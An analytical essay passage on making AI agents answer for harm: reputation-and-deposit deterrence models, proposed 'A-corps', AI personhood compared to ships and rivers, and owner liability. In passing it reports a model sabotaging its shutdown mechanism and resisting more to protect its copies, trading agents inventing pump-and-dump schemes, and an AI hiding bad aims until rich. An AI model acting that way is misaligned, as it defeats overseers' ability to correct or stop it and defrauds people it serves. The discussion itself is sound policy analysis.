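Suppose p is 0.5, V is 100 and G is 40. If the agent can't replace its identity, it loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average by cheating, which is more than 40, so it stays honest. If a new identity costs 10, the expected loss is only 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the agent cheats. Better policing wouldn't help, because the agent would lose only 10 even if it were always caught. To deter cheating, a new identity would have to cost more than 80, or the agent could put down a deposit that it forfeits if caught. With c at 10, the deposit would have to be more than 70, since 0.5 × (10 + 70) = 40.

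This rule covers a single decision and treats the gain from cheating as fixed, although a trusted agent handles more of other people's money and so can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in a model of an agent that decides in each period whether to serve its customers or rob them. The agent's reputation depends on its ratings and the length of the record behind them, and a better reputation brings in more business. An honest agent earns a fee on that business, while a dishonest one takes a much larger share at once, then pays to re-enter the market and starts again from a worse position.

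The effect is easiest to see when reputations change very slowly. In figures from their numerical examples, an honest agent earns 6 per cent of the money it handles, a dishonest one can take 70 per cent, and income is worth 90 per cent as much if it arrives one period later. Scale the amounts so that the most trusted agent handles $1,000 per period. A newcomer then handles $10, and re-entry costs $50. For the most trusted agent, $60 in fees every period is worth

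60 / (1 − 0.9) = $600

If it steals, it gets $700, pays $50 and later earns fees worth about $5 as a newcomer, for a total of $655, which is more than it would make by staying honest. A less trusted agent that handles $250 would make about $130 by stealing and $150 by staying honest, so it has no reason to steal.

A good reputation can thus make an agent more tempted to cheat, though customers usually assume the opposite. The effect can reverse if the agent is more patient. If it valued income one period later at 95 per cent of income today, each dollar of steady business would bring in fees worth $1.20, more than the 70 cents it could steal, so a better reputation would make it keener to stay honest.

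A deposit also helps keep agents honest. Suppose the most trusted agent must put down $200, which it loses if it steals, and tying up that money costs it 3 per cent per period. Honesty is then worth $540 to the agent and stealing about $455, so it stays honest. But Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit makes additional business less profitable, so an honest agent never puts more effort into its service and may put in less. Very large deposits could therefore leave a market with honest agents that do poor work.

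In their model, forcing a well-established agent to start again under a new name generally deters it more than letting it continue under the old one with worse ratings. This seems to contradict the warning about cheap identities, but an agent with a new name starts with almost no customers, while one that keeps its old name also keeps much of its long record. A new identity is a light penalty only if the agent can quickly win back its business. In the simple rule, c therefore has to include the cost of rebuilding a reputation as well as any registration fee.

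The model also assumes that an agent always pays for stealing afterwards. If some thefts could go undetected, stealing would be more attractive. The agent in the model calculates perfectly and cares about its income far into the future, which is a lot to assume of a language model.

### Ships, rivers and registers

In markets for AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, c can stay low. Gatta and colleagues describe a standard called ERC-8004 that gives each agent a public identity and lets customers record ratings of it. The identity doesn't have to belong to a known person, so whoever controls an agent with bad ratings can create another.

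Arbel and colleagues would make this harder. Each new A-corp would need its own registration and capital. Unregistered agents would have no access to ordinary financial services, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. Investigators could also discover that a new A-corp had the same owner as one that had cheated people. That would probably be the strongest deterrent, but it depends on the human owner, the only party in the arrangement who can't be copied.

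Some agents may have no owner to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The paper compares this AI to a ship. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and, if nobody comes forward to settle the claim, sell it to pay the victim. A court might similarly seize an AI's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

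Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can take apart and reassemble for practical reasons. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it was conscious, partly to recognise its place in Māori life. An AI could likewise be subject to penalties without having a right to vote. But it would need what they call an address, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity, so that people could find it and hold it to its duties.

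The ship is a better model for compensation than for deterrence. Selling a ship pays the injured party, and the threat of a sale gives the owner a reason to appear in court, but the sale does not change the ship's future behavior. A ship is also in one place, whereas someone may have another copy of an arrested program running elsewhere. The program's money is easier to hold than the program itself, provided the money is in an account a court can reach.

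### Who feels the penalty

The distinctive features of the A-corp all depend on whether the AI changes its behaviour because of the penalty. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, but they give no figures from it. Good results would be encouraging but limited, because a model that avoids a fine described in its instructions may be acting like a lawyer who advises a client and has nothing to lose herself.

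Arbel and colleagues do cite figures on shutdown. The research group Palisade tested whether models would let someone turn them off, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that had already resisted did so more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. If so, a model might also care about losing the A-corp that pays for those copies. But a model that was merely sensitive to wording could behave the same way, and earlier experiments found plenty of such sensitivity.

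Payoffs can shape what an AI does during training. Arbel and colleagues mention trading agents that, without being asked, developed pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader pushes up the price of a share and then sells. But a fine imposed after deployment can affect the manager only through its context. Most models' stated intentions poorly predicted their behaviour in a new conversation, so a manager's resolution to be careful might not last beyond the session in which it read the judgment.

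How far ahead an agent's goals reach also matters. An AI that runs a warehouse for years needs the A-corp to stay solvent, but a copy that exists for ten minutes to book a taxi has no use for money afterwards and loses nothing if the A-corp goes bankrupt next month. Arbel and colleagues would rely on the manager to supervise such copies, which is how companies deal with temporary staff, with mixed results. They also expect A-corps to do better when their AIs care about the A-corp's success.

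The human owner can weaken the incentive too. Arbel and colleagues concede in a note that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the money out of the A-corp as dividends and close it down. An agent that expected this would have little reason to protect the account. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. This could make a fine matter more to the agent, but the money would go toward something the owner doesn't want.

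An A-corp would also give the agent more power by helping it save money. An AI with bad aims might behave well until it had enough to do serious damage. Arbel and colleagues answer that assets in a registered A-corp are at least visible, so a court can confiscate them, and that an agent that can get rich lawfully has less reason to try to do so in secret. Both points are fair as long as the agent keeps its money where courts can find it.

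For now, people would probably respond to the penalties more reliably than the agents would. An owner who loses money can rewrite the manager's instructions or switch to another model. A developer whose models keep bankrupting A-corps will lose customers, so it has a reason to retrain the models. Arbel and colleagues also suggest training AIs inside A-corps, so that the A-corp's success or failure determines the reward. A fine could then change the model's weights, but it would be just one more training signal, and the model that learned from it might be a later version than the one that cheated Al.

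### Doing without a legal person

If the penalty mostly influences people's behaviour, the law could impose it on people directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm. The simplest way is to treat whatever an agent does as the act of the person or firm that uses it, which is roughly how the tribunal dealt with Air Canada's chatbot. California's AB 316 goes some way towards this by ruling out the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

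Arbel and colleagues object that this would be like fining Walmart when one of its employees goes on a killing spree, and leaving the employee alone. The employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself, while his managers may have no warning. The argument is strong when the wrongdoer has something of its own to lose, as the employee has his freedom, savings and family. But an A-corp may have little to lose, because it starts out with only what its owner chose to put in it.

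The law of dogs is a closer parallel, because a dog also acts on its own and can't pay for anything. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows his dog is dangerous must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful he was. Many American states make owners pay even for a first bite. A court may also order an owner to muzzle the dog or have it put down. These rules don't require anyone to blame the dog, and they still allow owners to train it.

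The traditional rule would need some changes for AI agents. Unlike a dog's tendency to bite, a dangerous tendency in a model's weights exists in every copy. Once one copy has done a certain kind of harm, it would make sense to treat everybody who knowingly runs the same model as warned. The developer should bear more responsibility than a dog breeder does, since it can change the model for everyone. Owners would still escape liability if nobody could trace the agent to them, so this approach needs thin identification as much as the A-corp does.

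A legislature could require every agent to carry a certificate that identifies a human or a firm, and require that person or firm to put down a deposit or buy insurance. Victims would get paid, and owners would have reason to take care, without the law creating a new kind of legal person. The A-corp adds an account that the AI itself has some reason to protect. That would be an advantage over insurance if agents responded to this incentive, particularly for long-running agents whose owners rarely check on them.

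### Passing the blame to the machine

Making the agent a legal person could also help people avoid liability. Suppose someone puts $1,000 into an A-corp and lets it trade, and it causes $50,000 of damage. With limited liability, he loses $1,000 and the victim bears the other $49,000. He also keeps the profits if things go well, so he has an incentive to take risks with other people's money. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, because he thinks they would be useful mainly for crime.

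Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability still leaves the owner with something to lose, and that a court could make him pay the rest if he had given the A-corp far too little money. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed, but they favour limits at first, partly to encourage people to adopt A-corps. They add that it may be unfair and pointless to make owners pay for harm they couldn't practically have prevented.

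That last argument is incomplete because the owner always decides whether to run the agent, how many copies to run and what to let them do, even if he may be unable to prevent a particular fraud. If he has to pay for all the damage, he will run the agent only when he expects it to be worth the risk, but if the A-corp pays up to $1,000 and strangers bear the rest, he will run it more often than he should. Unlimited liability, or compulsory insurance large enough to cover likely harms, would largely remove this problem while keeping the register and the keys.

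An owner might also avoid blame. Headlines said that Grok had apologised while xAI had admitted nothing, and a company could similarly announce that its A-corp had paid a fine and consider the matter closed. The payment would compensate the victim but do little for anyone who wants a guilty party to suffer. It also wouldn't explain what happened. If Al wanted to know why he had paid for a bottle of bourbon that didn't exist, he could learn from the A-corp's records which key had approved the sale, but he would have to ask the owner why the agent had been given that key.
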